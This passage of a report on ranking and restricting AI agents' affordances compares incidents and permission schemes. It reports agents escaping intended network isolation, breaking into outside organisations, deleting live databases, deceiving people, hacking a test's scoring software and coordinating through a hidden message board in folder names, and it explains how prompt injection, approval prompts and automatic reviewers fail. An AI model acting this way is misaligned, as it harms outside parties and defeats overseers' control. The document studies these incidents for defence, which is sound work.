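Some agents have caused serious harm using only the access their operators gave them. Stein reports that agents in ordinary use have mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. He attributes these incidents to tools that could take irreversible actions. Stix and colleagues describe a deletion in which the operator had forbidden the change but left the agent able to make it.

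#### The incidents compared

The last column of the table gives the restriction that seems most likely to have stopped each incident while still letting the agent do its job. These are judgments made after the fact, and nobody has rerun the incidents to test them.

| Incident | Harm | Affordances used | Unintended access | Restriction that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Break-in at another company; theft of private data and code | Code execution, package service, internet, credentials, messages between agents | Internet, outside credentials, messages | Provide packages from a store with no route to the internet |
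| Anthropic's evaluations | Break-ins at three organisations | Code execution, internet | Internet | Disconnect the test environment |
| AISI's 122 runs | Attempted supply-chain attack; deception of real people | Code execution, internet, online accounts, messages between agents | Accounts and messages, but not the internet | Allow downloads from listed sites and block posting |
| Medicare portal | Access to non-public files | A connection to the portal; the rest is unclear | Unclear | Perhaps a list of permitted destinations |
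| Database deletion | Loss of live data | Permission to change the database, through code or another tool | None | Remove permission to delete live data |

### What the incidents support

Internet access appears in four of the five rows, but at least three of those cases come from cybersecurity tests, in which testers asked an agent to break into something and gave it the tools to do so. The count therefore doesn't show that internet access is the most dangerous affordance overall. A collection of incidents from accounting departments would probably include more bad payments.

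Code execution has the same problem. It appears in almost every row, but these tests usually give the agent a shell. Suppose that 90% of all agents have a shell and that 90% of harmful incidents involve one. A shell would rank high in any count of incidents, even though agents with a shell would have incidents no more often than agents without one. To estimate how much an affordance contributes to risk, an auditor also needs to know how common it is among agents that caused no harm.

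The incidents give better evidence about which restriction matters for which harm. Tighter limits on outside connections would probably have stopped the three break-ins and AISI's attempted attack, but they would not have saved the databases. Removing the permission to delete live data would have saved them, but it would not have helped Hugging Face. This agrees with the earlier comparison of harms.

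They are also evidence against ranking credentials only by what the company has issued. OpenAI hadn't given its agents any Hugging Face credentials, but one agent found 14 of them in a single public dataset. An agent with internet access can also reach credentials that strangers have left exposed. The company can't revoke those, so part of the risk from credentials should be counted under internet access.

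None of these incidents clearly depended on spending authority or access to model weights. This is weak evidence that those two affordances are safe, because a test agent usually has no money to spend and can't read its own weights. The incidents also don't include deliberate misuse, such as GTG-1002's spying campaign, in which the human operators intended the break-ins.

### Unintended internet access

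Agents have repeatedly reached the internet when their operators thought they couldn't. At OpenAI, agents did so through the package service in late May and again in July. In Anthropic's four incidents, the connection was open from the start. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two independent testers found further cases in July of models trying to compromise outside systems, sometimes successfully. One of the testers, AISI, had deliberately left internet access on, so not every attack on outside systems involved unintended access.

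The pattern is clear enough to affect a ranking, but a simple count of incidents would exaggerate it. Anthropic's four incidents came from one partner's misconfigured tests, and OpenAI's came from one service that linked isolated machines to the outside. The incidents are better evidence of two ways a block can fail than of how often blocks fail.

The two failures need different checks. A company can find an open connection by trying to reach an outside address from the agent's environment before the agent starts. That test would probably have caught Anthropic's mistake. It would not have caught OpenAI's, because the direct route was closed and the agents had to find flaws in a service that was supposed to be there. To prevent that kind of failure, the company has to list every service that both the agent and the internet can reach, and remove any the agent doesn't need.

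A ranking can allow for a block that might fail. In the earlier invented example, an outsider's theft of customer details through a web connection cost an expected $12,000 a year. If a block on that connection has a 10% chance of being ineffective all year, the expected loss with the block is $1,200. Stripping the customer details from the tickets would still be worth up to $1,200 a year, even though the company believes it has blocked the only way to steal them. The 10% is also invented, and a company should use a higher figure for a capable model that looks for gaps than for one that doesn't.

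### Communication between agents

The list of seven affordances does not include communication between agents. In the Hugging Face incident, agents in separate environments used OpenAI's package service as a message board. It began in May, when one agent left a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. After the July repairs, the agents started a new board by putting messages in folder names.

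Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated on this board. A summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents that used the channel at about 1,200. Within four hours, the agents had a method of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent several days working together to get the scoring software to accept it.

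According to OpenAI, the agent that found the 14 Hugging Face credentials posted them on the board, which made them available to agents in other runs. Another agent later used a credential from the board to read protected data. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused the accounts and files it had left.

An auditor could leave communication between agents off the list and record the shared storage instead, treating communication as a combination of affordances already listed. The agents wrote to storage that they could reach and read what others had written, so their board was a form of shared memory. A company also can't turn off communication with one switch, because agents can leave messages in almost any shared place they can write to, as they did with the folder names.

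But recording each agent's storage separately would miss how communication changes a ranking. Suppose one agent reads customer details but can't send anything out, while another browses the web but sees no private data. Neither can leak the details alone, but if they share a folder, the first can write the details there and the second can send them out. This is the situation in Spera's proof about agents that pool their capabilities. With the earlier figures, the folder contributes $12,000 a year, which a review of each agent by itself would miss.

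For a company that runs several agents, it therefore seems best to give communication its own entry in the ranking and to assess any agents that share writable storage as one system. Communication would add no risk for an operations agent that works entirely alone, but it would start to matter if the company added a second agent that could read the first one's notes or change the same source code.

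The evidence doesn't show that communication between agents was necessary for the Hugging Face break-in. One group of agents built on the research model carried out most of it, and a single capable agent might have done the same more slowly. OpenAI describes communication between agents as a source of potential risk but not inherently a problem. Communication is also useful for ordinary work, so a company that bans it entirely may lose more than it gains.

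### Gaps in the evidence

Most of the detailed reports come from organisations that chose to publish them. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all had some reason to publish, since outsiders had noticed the damage at Hugging Face and AISI had to warn the people its agents had contacted. A company might tell nobody if an agent corrupted the company's own records. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent review. Until they do, theft and break-ins that affect others will probably be overrepresented in published reports.

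Outside review has helped somewhat. METR's investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, and they state that, apart from what their report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. However, they examined only July 7 to 13, which OpenAI had defined as the scope of the incident. The agents' first messages and the first takeover of the package service happened outside that period.

The test settings also differed from ordinary use. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all turned off cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI says its product guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. If so, internet access contributes less to risk for a customer's agent than for the one in the test, because the formula holds safeguards fixed and the test agent lacked them. This is OpenAI's own claim, though, and a company that runs an openly published model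 may have no such guardrails.

Tests can also miss problems that appear in use. Verma and Tkeshelashvili point out that Anthropic saw the most worrying behaviour of its Mythos Preview model only after it started using the model internally, because long tasks on connected systems are hard to test in a short period. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that not observing failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. A low rate of problems in a test is therefore a poor reason to move an affordance to the bottom of a ranking.

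The largest gap in the evidence is how often agents had the same access and nothing went wrong. AISI reports its total number of runs, so the rate there is 10 in 122, or about 8%. Anthropic reports only a partial total. To find similar cases, it looked for signs of internet access and then used Claude to review 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found only the four known incidents at that level of severity, or about one per 2.3 million transcripts reviewed, although Claude may have missed some.

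The two rates differ by a factor of almost 200,000, mainly because they count different things. AISI counted attempts at a very hard hacking task by some of the most capable models, while Anthropic counted transcripts that showed any sign of a connection and looked only for severe cases. Neither rate is an estimate of the chance that a company's own agent will misuse its web access next year. To estimate that, the company would have to record how many tasks its agent completes with each affordance switched on and how many of those tasks end badly.

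## What autonomy levels and permission schemes restrict first

Until a company has such records, it needs another basis for deciding what to restrict, and researchers and vendors have published several schemes that could help. Some rank levels of human supervision, others rank what the agent can reach, and others start from the situation in which it works. A company following one scheme may add an approval step where another scheme would have it remove a tool.

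### Schemes that order human involvement

Feng and colleagues explain their five autonomy levels with a single example agent, which can browse the web, operate other programs, run code and write documents. The user always makes the same request, for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. Only the user's role changes:

- An operator plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a report on request.
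- A collaborator divides the tasks with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time.
- A consultant comments while the agent plans and does the work.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it needs something, such as a password or consent to a consequential action.
- An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

The agent has the same tools at every level, so the levels can't be used to rank those tools. A company could move the operations agent from the highest level to the lowest without changing its shell, credentials or spending allowance.

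In practice, an agent's autonomy level affects its access. An agent with an approver can ask for a password when it reaches a login page, but an agent with only an observer has nobody to ask and needs the password in advance. More autonomy therefore tends to require more standing access. Feng and colleagues warn that stored credentials already raise security concerns at the approver level.

The levels can also exaggerate differences in risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a user's simple approval first. The second agent would appear safer in a test of fully autonomous performance, although the two carry similar risks if the user readily approves.

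Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate, given its tools and environment. If the developer added a tool that could change a database, the agent would need a new certificate. Feng and colleagues don't say which tools should concern the certifier most.

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents at all. Under the five levels above, that ban would forbid an unsupervised agent that can only call a calculator but allow one that holds production credentials and has an approver. Mitchell and colleagues may not intend this. Feng and colleagues note that Mitchell and colleagues use "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably, so they may mean agents with wide access. In either case, a ban on the top level doesn't establish which agents below it to restrict first.

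In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues, most of whom work at an ExxonMobil technology company, offer a procedure for choosing an agent's autonomy level. They rate what the agent can do from C1 to C5, and separately decide how much autonomy to allow it, from A1 to A5. They say Feng and colleagues lack such a procedure.

| Allowed level | The person's role | What the agent may do |
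|---|---|---|
| A1 | Carries out the task and calls the agent for parts of it | Small tasks on request |
| A2 | Gives instructions and makes the decisions | Analyse and recommend, but not act |
| A3 | Supervises | Act, if a person approves, the action is reversible or safeguards limit the damage |
| A4 | Sets goals and constraints | Act without step-by-step supervision, even irreversibly |
| A5 | Sets policies | Run whole operations within those policies |

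The capability rating caps the autonomy level, so an agent rated C4 can have A4 at most. Reviewers then decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they move down one level and assess the risk again. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, the company has to redesign the system before deploying it.

The operations agent is probably at A4, because it deploys to production without sign-off. At A3, the company would have to require sign-off again unless it could reliably reverse a deployment or limit the damage. At A2, the agent could no longer deploy at all. The scale therefore restricts unsupervised action first, then action itself, and never restricts what the agent reads. An agent at A2 could still read customer details in the tickets and leak them through a web request, unless the reviewers counted the request as an action.

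Zheng and colleagues apply the procedure to two systems their company has deployed. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. They rate it C4 but allow it only A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data that depends on it. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. They rate it C3 and allow it A2, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and a company can't undo installing equipment of the wrong size in a well.

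The data system was rated as a whole. Each of its specialised agents reaches only C3, but together they can find a gap, diagnose the cause and start the repair, which is C4 behaviour. Rating agents together is a sensible precaution for any company whose agents can call on one another.

Zheng and colleagues say that the two deployments show the framework manages risk effectively, but they don't report how often either system failed or how it would have performed at another level. The examples show that a company can use the procedure, but not that it prevents harm.

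### Schemes that order access

Stein set out to measure how people use agents, but his categories also put tools in an order. He collected public MCP servers from GitHub and a registry called Smithery, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove entries that weren't real servers. The remaining 19,388 servers offered the 177,436 tools in his study. He classified them in three ways, again with the model's help:

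- **Direct impact.** Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent.
- **Generality.** A narrow tool works in one constrained environment, such as a single company's service. A general tool opens an unconstrained one, such as the web or a whole computer.
- **Stakes.** Each tool gets the stakes of the occupation it supports. These come from a US survey that asks workers how their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or money.

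Stein thinks general action tools expand what an agent can do the most, followed by narrow action tools, then perception and reasoning tools. Higher stakes add to the risk. General tools are worrying partly because they are harder to govern. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose and danger, while a browser can download either a file the agent needs or malware.

The rise in action tools from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026 is measured in downloads. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and he counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If developers install a server with nine action tools and one reading tool 100 times, that adds 900 uses of action tools and 100 of reading tools, even if their agents only read. Stein also warns that the figures may mostly reflect pilots rather than routine work.

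The direction of the change is still fairly convincing. Among tools from registered companies, the share of action tools rose from 21% to 71%. General tools rose from 41% to 50% of all downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that can act. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A company that adopts popular tools without reviewing them is therefore increasingly likely to give its agent the types of tools that Stein ranks highest.

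The classification is less reliable for generality than for direct impact. Human experts agreed with the model on 81% of tools for direct impact and 72% for generality. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.7 for direct impact and 0.3 for generality, where 1 is perfect. The top of Stein's ranking depends on both classifications, so a company should check the generality of its own tools by hand.

Two other features make the order a poor guide to some harms. Internet search counts as perception, near the bottom, although it exposes an agent to planted instructions and may send data out. The stakes also depend on the occupation, not on what the tool can destroy. Systems administration counts as medium-stakes work, so a tool that can delete a live database would probably land in the middle group. Stein says he doesn't measure risk directly, and he discusses both prompt injection and database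 deletion elsewhere in the study.

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) published in November 2025, combines access and supervision in one ordering. It defines agency as the range of actions an agent is able and permitted to take, which covers what this report calls affordances and permissions. Autonomy is how freely the agent decides and acts within that range. AWS illustrates the matrix's four scopes with an agent that schedules meetings.

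| Scope | What the agent may do | The scheduling agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Read only, when a person asks | Finds times when everyone is free |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Make changes that a person has approved | Suggests a time and sends the invitation once the user agrees |
| 3. Supervised agency | Make changes without approval, after a person starts the task | Books the best time itself |
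| 4. Full agency | Start tasks itself and act across many systems | Notices in a meeting summary that people agreed to meet, then books a time |

A company that moves an agent down from Scope 4 first stops it from starting its own tasks. The company then requires approval for changes, and removes the agent's ability to make them only at Scope 1. AWS lists memory across long sessions under Scope 3 and self-improvement under Scope 4, so the matrix gives some idea of where those two affordances belong.

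The operations agent is in Scope 3 if a person starts each task and in Scope 4 if a new ticket starts it automatically. The agent deploys without sign-off in both scopes, so a malicious ticket could cause the same outage in either. Moving the agent from Scope 3 to Scope 2 would therefore protect this company much more than moving it from Scope 4 to Scope 3. However, AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a shorter guide to the same scheme, describes Scope 4 as the riskiest.

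AWS acknowledges that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse, but its scopes raise both together. Scope 1 includes both an agent that can read a wide range of private data but change nothing and one that can read only a public timetable. The matrix is more useful as a plan for introducing an agent gradually. AWS advises companies to start at Scope 1 or 2, move up as their controls improve, and consider tightening the limits automatically when monitoring detects suspicious behaviour.

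Two common coding agents turn such ideas into default settings in different ways. According to Stein, Claude Code's settings allow or block specific narrow tools and require the user to review potentially risky general ones, such as fetching data from websites. OpenCode's defaults, described earlier, depend more on where a file is and whether it is likely to hold secrets.

Suppose a web page contains instructions to copy a key out of the project. Claude Code's review of web access lets the user stop the agent before it reads the page, though the address may look harmless. OpenCode's prompt comes later, when the agent tries to open a protected file. If the key is in an environment variable instead, a rule about files may not cover it. Neither default ranks all the agent's affordances, and users who tire of the prompts can often turn them off.

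### Schemes that order by situation

Stix and colleagues start with the deployment context, meaning the environment an AI system works in and the job it does there. In a military environment, a system that transcribes old documents poses much less danger than one that helps select targets. They consider a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe damage and spread before anyone has time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, some military uses, and AI research and development. They recommend against deploying AI for a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

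An organisation first assesses the context, then considers affordances, and then permissions. For each affordance, Stix and colleagues recommend checking whether the task needs it, what harmful actions it could enable, and whether a more advanced system might manipulate people into granting more. For permissions, they recommend applying least privilege and comparing the benefits of broader permissions with the risks of reduced oversight.

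The chapter that sets out these steps doesn't rank affordances. It names internet access, code execution and the ability to create cloud accounts as examples, but every affordance goes through the same checks. An organisation that needs all three for a task would learn that it should limit each of them, but not which to limit first.

The check on harmful actions is also much easier for a narrow tool than for a general one, because a company could list everything its agent can do with a calendar, but no one can list everything an agent can do with a shell. Stein's distinction between narrow and general tools would help identify the affordances whose possible actions can't be listed, so that a company has to limit the agent's environment instead.

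Context can still change the ranking. The operations agent's company runs an online service, so an outage would probably be expensive but recoverable. If the same agent maintained software for a power grid, a bad deployment could cut power to hospitals before anyone reversed it, and the deployment credentials would rank well above access to customer details. The scheme is useful for deciding which of several agents deserves attention first, but it isn't enough on its own to rank a single agent's affordances.

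Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, starts from what the agent reads. Clinton is Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and he recommends that security officers answer four questions about any proposed agent:

1. What untrusted content does it take in?
2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
3. How much damage could it do if it were misaligned?
4. Can the company see what it does and tell its actions from a user's?

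If the agent takes in no untrusted content, Clinton considers the risk specific to agents close to zero and advises moving quickly. If it does take in untrusted content, the remaining questions determine how tightly to limit it. He calls a list of permitted outbound destinations the strongest control against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent then has nowhere to send what it has stolen. A proxy that the agent can't change or bypass should enforce the list. He also recommends keeping valuable credentials out of the agent's environment and removing particular actions, such as deletion, from its tools.

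These priorities suit theft by outsiders well. They are less convincing as a general rule, because an agent can do harm without reading anything hostile, as when agents deleted live databases by mistake. Clinton's third question would reveal that danger, but an officer who stopped after the first might miss it.

Clinton's own example also shows the limits of starting with untrusted content. Anthropic built an agent to help when one of its services failed. It could read internal logs, use the company's Slack workspace and draft documents. Clinton's team found no untrusted content, no permission to edit or delete anything, and no connection to outside systems. The worst outcome they could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an already restricted internal channel.

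In November 2025, Anthropic replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Opus 4.5 without changing the agent's tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident, the agent found the cause before a human arrived. It then used Slack to ask another agent, which could write code, for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production, and Anthropic now uses this kind of cooperation regularly.

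Nothing went wrong, but the team had missed one thing the agent could do. Its tools allowed only messages and documents, yet one of its messages led to a code change. Clinton concludes that companies should limit access and actions rather than rely on what they believe a model can't do. This advice is reasonable as long as "access" includes every other agent that can receive a request.

### Limiting reach or limiting independence

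Most of these schemes combine the two approaches to some extent, but they disagree about whether a company worried about an agent should first reduce what the agent can reach or how much it does without a person.

The best argument for limiting reach is that the limit holds even if the model behaves badly. AWS makes this case in another post, which recommends fixed controls outside the agent over its tools, operations and data. An attacker can't loosen these controls by manipulating the model. They also work at night, at the agent's full speed, and after the company switches to a more capable model. Approval depends on a person who understands the request and takes the time to read it, and Feng and colleagues worry about users who approve requests without thinking.

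Requiring approval protects poorly against data theft. Suppose the company restores sign-off for the operations agent's deployments. The agent then reads a malicious ticket with instructions to open a web page whose address contains a customer's details. Because this isn't a deployment, nobody is asked to approve it, and the details leave with the page request. The company could require approval for every page, but the reviewer would have to inspect many harmless addresses to catch the malicious one. A list of permitted sites would stop the theft even if nobody noticed the attempt, as long as the list also applied to the shell.

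A fixed number of steps between human checks has the same weakness, because it treats reading ten manuals the same as deleting ten databases. An agent can also do serious damage in its first step. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

The best argument for limiting an agent's independence is that good and bad actions often need the same access. In Zheng and colleagues' drilling system, the job that repairs missing data can also corrupt data, so removing the agent's permission to run it would also prevent repairs. A person who reviews a particular job can sometimes tell whether it makes sense, whereas a general permission allows all such jobs. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the access restrictions in their own scheme also make an AI system less useful, so organisations will face pressure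 to loosen them.

Limits on the operations agent's reach therefore work poorly for deployment. The company wants the agent to ship fixes, and the credentials that allow this also let it ship faulty ones. The company can restrict those credentials to one service, but a bad deployment to that service would still cause an outage. Requiring sign-off at least gives someone the chance to reject a bad deployment.

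Anthropic's incident agent is a harder case for limits on reach, because it obtained a code change without any new tools. Blocking messages to other agents could have prevented this, but the team hadn't thought of it. The requirement for human review kept the change out of production until someone had checked it. Requiring approval at the point where the harm would occur can protect against routes that were missed when listing what an agent can access.

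These considerations favour limiting what an agent can reach when it rarely needs the affordance, and when the risk is theft, where the harmful step may look like ordinary work. Limiting how independently it acts makes more sense for powerful actions that are part of its job. A company could reasonably use both kinds of limit on the same agent.

However, it can't always place the results on a single scale. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, treats permitted actions, limits, autonomy and approvals as separate dimensions of an agent's authority. One grant of authority counts as no greater than another only if it is no more permissive on any dimension. This is a partial order, so if each grant is more permissive than the other on some dimension, neither ranks above the other. Two otherwise identical versions of the operations agent illustrate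 the problem.

| | Web requests | Changes, including deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Listed sites only | No approval |
| Version 2 | Any site | Approval required |

Version 1 has tighter limits on web access but looser limits on making changes, so neither version has less authority overall. Version 1 protects better against the theft of customer details, and Version 2 protects better against an outage. AWS's matrix would put Version 2 in Scope 2 and Version 1 in Scope 3 or 4, which makes Version 2 look safer, even though Version 1 is safer for a company that mainly fears theft.

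Shajari tested his system for managing authority only with a simulated trading agent, so there is little evidence of how well it would work elsewhere. The point about comparison follows from the definition and doesn't depend on those tests. It also means a company shouldn't expect one scale of autonomy levels to put all its possible restrictions in the right order.

### The schemes compared

A blank in the table means that the scheme, as described above, doesn't rank the affordance. The second column is partly interpretation, since Stein doesn't recommend restrictions in a fixed order and Feng and colleagues leave the choice of level to the developer. None of the schemes ranks access to model weights, and only Stein's ranks spending authority. A company whose agent has either would have to assess it separately.

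| Scheme | What it restricts first | Code execution | Internet access | Credentials | Persistent memory | Spending authority | Self-modification | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Action without the user | | | | | | | |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Full autonomy | | | | | | | |
| Zheng and colleagues | Unsupervised action, especially if irreversible | | | | | | | |
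| Stein | General action tools | Highest group | Search low; browser control highest | Login tools count as action | Low, as reasoning | Action, often high-stakes | AI-written tools add risk | |
| AWS | Tasks that the agent starts itself | | Direct access to outside systems from Scope 3 | Read-only in Scope 1 | Scope 3 | | Scope 4 | |
| Claude Code, as Stein describes it | Risky general tools | | User reviews web fetching | | | | | |
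| OpenCode's defaults | Access outside the project folder | Allowed inside the folder | | Asks before opening files that usually hold secrets | | | | |
| Stix and colleagues | Deployment in high-stakes settings | | | | | | | |
| Clinton | Outbound connections, if the agent reads untrusted content | Adds risk; isolate it | Permitted destinations only | Keep out of the agent's environment | | | Agent can't change its network proxy | |

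## Deciding the order of restriction for one agent

A company may do better to restrict another affordance before its agent's riskiest one. The riskiest affordance is often the one the agent needs most, so restricting it can make the agent much less useful. A restriction that limits the agent less may already prevent part of the same harm. The company can also restrict an affordance in several ways, some of which barely reduce the risk.

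### What restrictions cost

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents, all running on the same model, on ordinary programming tasks with attacks hidden in the surrounding files, tools and services. The researchers compared results with each security setting on and off. The table shows the change, in percentage points, when a setting was on.

| Setting | Change in successful attacks | Change in requested work completed |
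|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | −56.3 | −24.5 |
| Read-only mode | −7.5 | −34.0 |
| List of permitted commands | −48.1 | −1.5 |
| List of forbidden commands | −40.4 | +5.2 |
| Limits on file locations | −48.1 | +0.3 |

Network isolation stopped the most attacks, but it also blocked work that needed the network, which accounted for 161 of the 162 additional failed checks. The list of forbidden commands improved the work, partly because some attacks had tricked agents into copying signing keys into their reports. A company could adopt a restriction like that without first ranking the agent's affordances.

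Each setting had its own attacks and its own tasks, usually only two, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Isolation would have interfered less with tasks that rarely use the network. Zhu and colleagues warn that an agent may be able to use a permitted command to do something forbidden.

How much a restriction reduces task success and raises running costs also depends on the model. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 89 command-line tasks, first with full access and then under a strict policy that removed administrator rights, made system files read-only and limited network access to listed sites. Under the strict policy, every model completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost per task rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and its cost per task rose by 21%.

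The losses in performance from different restrictions can also overlap. Removing only the agents' administrator rights lowered average success from 72.5% to 66.9% on the 82 tasks that were still possible under the strict policy. Adding the file and network limits lowered it by another 1.8 points, so most of the loss came with the first restriction. Davidovich and colleagues measured the policy's effect on the agents' performance but not how much security it provided.

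Their study suggests a way to estimate in advance how much a restriction would reduce an agent's performance. They replayed each task's known solution under the strict policy. Where the solution still worked, the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks where the known solution failed but another was possible, their success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The operations agent's company could replay several months of past fixes under a proposed restriction and count how many no longer work.

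### Four grades of restriction

A company can remove an affordance, narrow it, require approval for its use, or only log its use. The table applies these levels of restriction to the operations agent's deployment credentials.

| Grade | What changes | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | The agent proposes a fix and an engineer deploys it | The agent has no other route to the live service |
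| Narrow | The credentials work on one service only | Software enforces the limit, and little harm is possible within it |
| Require approval | An engineer accepts or rejects each deployment | The engineer reads and understands the request |
| Only log | The agent deploys freely and the company keeps a record | Someone notices the harm in time to undo it |

The grades usually get weaker down the table, but not always. A credential limited to one service gives little protection if that service holds all the customer data, and a careful reviewer might then give more.

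Logging prevents nothing by itself, so Zhu and colleagues left it out of their tests. It suits harms that the company can reverse, such as a wasteful purchase of cloud capacity, much better than theft. Among 40 coding agents, the researchers confirmed logging in 22, and 20 of those have it on by default. They confirmed a read-only mode in 31, of which 30 leave it off until the user chooses it.

Narrowing an agent's access can reduce the need for approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how limiting the files and network destinations available to Claude Code lets it work with fewer interruptions. The two limits depend on each other. Anthropic explains that without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out sensitive files, and without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access. A company that tested each limit alone would therefore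 underestimate the value of both.

### How carefully people review requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't show that they are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some of what it asks them to approve.

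Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These figures may be too pessimistic for a company's own engineers, because the testers worked in a practice environment where a bad command could not hurt anything they cared about. Anthropic was also making the case for a product feature that replaces human approval.

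People did much better in an experiment with fewer and clearer requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who were asked about each action separately blocked 59.6% of those seven. Each request described the action in plain language, and whether to allow it was partly a matter of taste. For example, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but few let it announce their trip publicly.

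Another group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. The rules were rarely at fault. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. A standing rule helps only if it allows or blocks an action without asking the user.

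*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges. People probably overstate how careful they are, but the last figure fits the idea that they pay more attention to rare and consequential requests.

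Even an attentive reviewer may be unable to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files to user review. In 80 of those 105, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. Approving a routine-looking setup script, for instance, authorises whatever code it contains.

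Approval requirements also tend to weaken without anyone deciding to remove them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and Anthropic says that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything without approval.

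#### Automatic review

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second model review the agent's riskier actions. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model reviews shell commands and web requests, but not edits within the project or file reads. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. This makes it harder for the agent, or an outsider who plants text, to persuade the reviewer to approve an action. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

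Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. It did slightly worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

The independent test by Zhu and colleagues also supports automatic review, although less strongly. Switching off the separate model that reviewed requests raised attack success from 29.2% to 95.6%, but it also raised the share of work completed from 77.1% to 95.4%, so the reviewer had blocked a fair amount of legitimate work.

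For the operations agent, automatic review seems reasonable for the many small commands it runs while investigating a fault. Production deployments are rarer and more consequential, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. An engineer who sees three deployment requests a day, each with a plain description of what will change, is likely to review them better than one who sees two hundred shell commands.

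### Working backwards from wrong answers

A company that doesn't yet know which permissions to restrict can look at the mistakes a model makes on questions about its intended job. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, set out this method in three steps:

1. Run the model on a benchmark that resembles the intended use.
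2. Take the questions that it answers wrongly, and list the affordances and permissions an agent would need to carry out each wrong answer.
3. Restrict whatever the wrong answers need and the right answer does not.

The method is a way to apply least privilege. It is attractive because the company can start without first mapping everything the agent can reach.

Their example concerns an agent that helps a US intelligence agency label classified documents. An analyst uploads 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing. Some lines are marked unclassified, secret or top secret, but others are unmarked. Another analyst, who is cleared only for secret material, asks for a summary. The agent has to decide what to do with the unmarked lines.

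| Answer | What the agent does with the unmarked lines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Marks them all top secret and leaves them out, without telling the analyst | May classify harmless material too highly |
| B | Marks them all unclassified and includes them, without telling the analyst | May reveal top-secret material |
| C | Leaves them unmarked and includes them | May reveal top-secret material |
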